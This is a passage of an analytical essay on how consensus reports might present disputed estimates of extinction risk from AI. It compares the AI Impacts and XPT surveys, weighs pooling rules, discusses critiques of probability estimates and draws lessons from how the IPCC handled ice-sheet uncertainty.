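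This is a problem for any survey that asks for a percentage. If some AI researchers write 5% only to mean "unlikely, but not negligible", they could write 1 in 10,000 on a different form and mean the same thing. Dividing the AI Impacts median by 600,000 would not be a valid correction, though, because there is no evidence that researchers would react as strongly as the graduates did.

An employee of the institute, commenting personally on its announcement, expects a smaller effect among experts, most of whom already had views, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still be a factor of 600. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability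 domains". AI Impacts could measure the effect on researchers by giving a random half of its respondents the "1 in X" version, as it already does with different wordings.

Both groups in the XPT answered the same questions, so format alone doesn't explain the gap between them. Format could explain part of the gap if experts are less practised than superforecasters at distinguishing 0.1% from 1%.

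### The record on AI progress

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

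Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to outcomes that later occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
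| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

People usually trust superforecasters over experts because of their record, but on AI that record is worse than the experts'. Expecting little change worked well on many of the 38 questions but failed on the four about AI. The superforecasters' record is therefore a weaker reason to prefer their estimate of 0.38%.

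This does little to support the experts' 3%. Most of them were surprised too, and the four questions were about how quickly AI would improve, on which the two sides of the 2023 project largely agreed in the long run. The experts were also not better judges of technology in general. They expected more change than superforecasters in green technology too, which made them less accurate there. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when experts had forecast $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50.

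The institute found correlations close to zero between the accuracy of people's short-range forecasts and their estimates of extinction risk. None was statistically significant, so short-range accuracy gives no reason to prefer higher or lower estimates. Low estimates did go with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts. The five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores gave a median of 0.24% for extinction caused by AI, against 3% for all AI experts. But five people is a very small sample, and superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better at predicting each other.

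### Forecasts since 2025

Experts have continued to underestimate AI progress. They gave AI even odds of scoring at least 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but the UN panel reports a score of 88% in 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters roughly every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on answers from April and May, reports nearly the same forecasts of AI progress from both groups. Both give a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Superforecasters also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than experts do.

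*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the newest risk forecasts, from May and June 2026. Superforecasters were no less worried than experts that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, and the median expert gave it 62%.

The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If intermediate progress carries an intermediate risk, an overall estimate would fall between the two, below the 12% from the XPT's thirty AI specialists and possibly close to the superforecasters' 2.13%. The new panel is much larger and includes economists, policy experts and highly cited AI scientists, so its lower figures fit the suspicion that the XPT's AI specialists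 were unusually worried. The institute's summary gives no superforecaster median for this question, so it is unclear whether superforecasters' risk estimates have risen along with their expectations of AI.

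## Which distribution should a report convey?

A report should not average the published figures, because they are estimates of different things. The AI Impacts median of 5% covers disempowerment as well as extinction and has no deadline, while the XPT medians of 3% and 0.38% are for extinction alone by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 figures are for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and they depend on the pace of AI progress. The figures also come from different groups and different years.

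The AI Impacts survey has no median for extinction alone, so the figures cannot be converted into one another. Averaging 5% and 0.38% would not give the probability of any particular event. Only the two XPT medians share an outcome, a deadline and a year. A consensus report can handle these differences in at least five ways.

### Give no probability

Both editions of the International AI Safety Report have taken this course. The best case for it is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count how often similar events have happened, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids,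 because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has such a theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgement, backed by the forecaster's record.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's track record can't show whether they exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, one would have to check about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

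Those numbers depend on the mix of questions. The thought experiment spreads the true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, so only one question in a hundred is about a rare event. If a forecaster instead gave 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability was one in a million, almost certainly none would happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%. A test could therefore expose gross exaggeration if it had enough rare-event questions with known outcomes. The argument still holds for extinction from AI, because such a test would provide little evidence of anyone's skill at judging that risk.

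Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so an official who acts on a number must be able to explain it. They do accept forecasts of AI milestones, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report takes much the same position. Kapoor belonged to its writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, but this does not show that they set its policy. Bengio and colleagues state that the chair had ultimate responsibility, and the senior advisers also included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned publicly that AI could escape human control.

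Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, therefore misses their point when it accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief. Hickman makes a better argument in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), which is that everyone who argues about policy is already forecasting, and words hide how much the forecasts differ. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and "negligible" is an estimate too. They could answer that people also interpret numbers very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Still, anyone who hears "15%" knows what she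 was claiming, which they wouldn't from "optimist" alone.

On balance, their argument is strong against a panel that endorses a probability but weaker against one that only reports various groups' answers.

### Give the researchers' median

Suppose seven researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 65%. The median is 5%. Its main advantage is that a few careless or strategic answers can hardly change it. But for the same reason, it doesn't reflect how far above 5% the three highest estimates are.

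The case for using the AI Impacts median is that researchers know the technology best and no other survey has asked so many of them about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore such surveys, and reply that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world. A defender of the median could say that a consensus report is supposed to describe expert opinion, whether or not the experts are right.

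That is a fair defence of using the survey, but the median alone describes the answers poorly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites the same survey for the statement that many machine-learning researchers see a probability above 10%. This is roughly right, since 47% answered 10% or more to the general question, but that question was about AI progress and not specifically about superintelligence. Reporting that the median is 5% leaves a very different impression from reporting that nearly half of respondents said at least 10%, though both summarise the same answers.

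### Give a pooled average

Two rules are in common use. The mean gives 16.2% for the invented panel. The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 10% becomes 1 to 9. It then multiplies the seven odds together, takes the seventh root, and turns the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*₇)^(1/7) ≈ 0.0515, and 0.0515 / 1.0515 ≈ 4.9%.

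The table shows what happens when one person leaves or changes their answer.

| Panel | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 5% | 16.2% | 4.9% |
| Without the person at 65% | 3.5% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| With 0.1% changed to one in a million | 5% | 16.1% | 1.9% |

The person at 65% accounts for more than half of the mean, so the mean gives a worried minority a lot of weight. It barely changes with how confident the sceptics are. The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to their confidence, and one very confident sceptic can cut it by more than half. A single answer of 0% would make it zero whatever the others thought. If one person answers 0% and another 100%, as happened in the AI Impacts survey, it is undefined unless someone first adjusts those answers.

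The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean. If one of several experts is right and you have no idea which, you should adopt the mean of their probabilities. The mean also keeps the probabilities of all possible outcomes adding up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds can fail to do this. If exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two, it gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

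A commenter on the post responds with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Other commenters report that both the median and the geometric mean of odds have been more accurate than the mean on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. But people could check the outcomes of those questions, and it is uncertain whether the result also holds for forecasts of extinction.

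The right way to combine the estimates depends on why the experts disagree. If each has seen different evidence, a very low estimate may reflect something the others don't know, and the geometric mean of odds takes that into account. If they hold rival worldviews, of which at most one is roughly right, the arithmetic mean fits better. The 2023 project with sceptics and concerned experts found that they disagreed mostly because of their worldviews, so the arithmetic mean is the better choice here, even though it is the rule most easily distorted by a single very high estimate.

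The two XPT medians, 0.38% and 3%, have a mean of 1.7% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.1%. The two rules give closer results here than they did for the panel because taking medians first removed the extreme answers. The weights matter about as much as the rule. Weighting the medians by group size (88 superforecasters and 29 AI specialists) lowers the mean to 1.0%.

A reader who saw only the average, "1.7%", could not recover the group figures from it and would not learn that there was a disagreement. Someone who has to make a decision may need a single number, and a stated rule for calculating one is better than a vague impression, but policymakers can calculate an average themselves if the report gives the group figures.

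### Favour forecasters with a proven record

A report could print the superforecasters' 0.38% because they have shown forecasting skill on some questions. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer the superforecasters' estimates to the AI specialists' if they had to use either, because earlier research found that trained generalists outperform domain experts. The XPT results published since then weaken this argument, because superforecasters did no better than experts overall and worse on AI. Relying only on people with proven forecasting skill could also exclude the worried minority entirely. If the two best forecasters on the invented panel were the people who answered 0.1% and 1%, the report would print something near 0.5%.

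A more careful version tests experts on questions from their own field. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, brought 22 specialists to two workshops and first asked them about quantities whose true values were known. They gave weight to experts whose ranges contained the true value about as often as they should and were not needlessly wide. Only eight experts met the threshold, and the main results come from their answers. Bamber and colleagues say the method is good at finding people who know the limits of their own knowledge, and that these people are not always the most eminent.

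AI researchers could take a similar test on benchmark results or the cost of training models. The results would be a good reason to trust some people's forecasts of capabilities over others'. The test is less useful for forecasts of extinction, because extinction depends on the goals that AI systems may acquire and on how governments respond, and a person can predict benchmark scores very well without understanding either.

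### Print the spread by group

The last option is to report each group's range separately, along with the question and the date, as in the example table below. The XPT quartiles (the points below which a quarter and three quarters of the answers lie) come from Narayanan and Kapoor.

| Group and year | Event | Low end | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI conference authors, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | 0% (5th percentile) | 5% | 70% (95th percentile) |
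| 29 AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.25% (25th percentile) | 3% | 12% (75th percentile) |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | near 0% (25th percentile) | 0.38% | 1% (75th percentile) |

As the table shows, a quarter of the AI specialists gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median. The specialists' upper quartile is 48 times their lower quartile, while their median is only eight times the superforecasters'. Reporting only the two medians, 3% for specialists and 0.38% for superforecasters, therefore makes the specialists seem to agree far more than they did.

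Campaigners and officials may each quote the row that suits them, but they already quote figures selectively, and a table with the wording and dates beside each figure makes this easier to catch. A more serious worry is that an official report would lend authority to numbers that the people who gave them can't justify. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Yet they also ask forecasters to publish their process and evidence, and praise the XPT for doing so. A table with a plain note on methods would partly meet that request.

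The note should also say that the range from 0% to 70% is not a margin of error, because the answers could all be too high or all too low.

### Whether the difference matters for policy

If about eight billion people are alive when a catastrophe strikes, a 0.38% chance of extinction implies about 30 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by the probability), and a 3% chance implies 240 million. Both figures are enormous even without counting future generations, so the argument for precaution doesn't depend on treating extinction as infinitely bad. On this view, the dispute over the probability hardly matters, because either estimate justifies precaution.

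Bengio, Cohen and colleagues make a related argument that needs no exact probability. When a harm would be extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown, they write, the precautionary principle requires people to assess the risk carefully before taking it, as biologists do with research that makes pathogens more dangerous. But they also call the likelihood "non-negligible" and cite the survey in support. They need a claim like this because an unknown likelihood alone would justify precautions against alien invasion, which Narayanan and Kapoor give as an example of a threat that governments reasonably ignore.

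The size of the estimate does matter for measures with serious downsides. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would prevent about 3 million expected deaths on the lower estimate and 24 million on the higher one. Requiring companies to report dangerous incidents would be worth it on either estimate. A long halt to AI development might be worth it only on the higher estimate, if it delayed medical advances that would have saved ten million lives. The choice of estimate can also change how AI risk compares with other problems. Spread over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the lower estimate comes to about 390,000 expected deaths a year, fewer than the roughly 1.2 million caused by road accidents, and the higher one comes to about 3 million.

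The estimate's reliability also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even a 1% risk of billions of deaths could seem to justify drastic policies, so they object to basing such policies on a guess. They recommend measures that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is tiny. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter AI Snake Oil, replied that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, so policies should work in that case too. Hickman asks which range Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. The question also applies to consensus reports, because governments can't check a policy against a range they haven't been given.

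Another reader of the essay points out that every figure in the table depends on what people expect to be done about the risk. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth and everyone was sure that engineers would deflect it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the mission would still be a terrible mistake. Similarly, the low estimates of XPT participants who expected effective regulation are no argument against regulation. For policy, it would be more useful to ask people for two estimates, one with a given measure and one without it.

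### What climate scientists did about ice sheets

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" to mean a probability of 66–100% and "very likely" to mean 90–100%, as Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*. It rates confidence separately, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The likelihood terms would be little help with AI, because "very unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 10%, including both XPT medians. The confidence rating would be more useful, since a panel could report a probability and mark it as low confidence.

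Readers can also misunderstand words that a report has defined. The IPCC's 2013 assessment gave a "likely" range for sea level, which its authors meant to have a probability of about two thirds. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that relied on this range without help from an IPCC author. Four treated the range as having a 90% probability, and none used the intended meaning.

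Like an AI catastrophe, the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet would be severe, and its risk is poorly understood and disputed. In its first three assessments, from 1990 to 2001, the IPCC judged that the ice sheet was unlikely to contribute much to sea level this century and left a large contribution out of its projection tables. By 2007, observations that the models couldn't explain had undermined this judgement. The IPCC wrote of the effects of ice flow that "there is no consensus on their magnitude" (quoted in RealClimate, 2007). It projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100, excluding any future speeding-up of ice flow, and said that larger values were possible.

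Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, objected that policymakers focus on the numbers in consensus reports and need to hear about extreme possibilities that "consensus may exclude or downplay". In extracts in Grist's *climate change the limits of consensus*, they add that the IPCC could have used structured interviews with experts. India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) summarises a letter to *Science* that accused them of "several misleading statements". Their criticism applies only partly to AI, because the International AI Safety Report gives no range that could suggest a false upper limit.

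The 2019 study by Bamber and colleagues supplied the missing expert estimates. For warming of 5 °C, it gave a median contribution from ice sheets of 51 cm by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. In its Sixth Assessment Report (2021), the IPCC kept these estimates out of its main projections, whose "likely" range includes only processes that scientists understand with at least medium confidence. A second, wider range draws on the expert study and on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. The IPCC marked this range as low confidence and gave it no likelihood term. According to RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)*, the IPCC also wrote that a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" if emissions are very high.

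So there is a precedent for publishing expert judgement about a disputed catastrophe without endorsing it. But Horton and Grandey write that planners have "great difficulty" deciding when to use the models and when to use the experts, and the pair have developed a way to merge the two into one distribution.

The analogy with AI fails in several ways. Ice sheets obey physical laws, satellites have measured them for decades, and during a warm period 125,000 years ago they shrank enough for the sea to stand 4 to 6 m higher. AI has no comparable record. Climate scientists also separate human choices from physics by making a projection for each emissions scenario, whereas most estimates of AI risk mix the behaviour of the technology with guesses about what governments will do. A report could partly fix this by asking for estimates under each of the OECD's four paths for AI progress. The largest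 difference, which is harder to fix, is that the ice-sheet experts widened a range that models had already provided, and no model provides one for extinction caused by AI. A panel that copied the IPCC's layout could therefore print only the low-confidence range.
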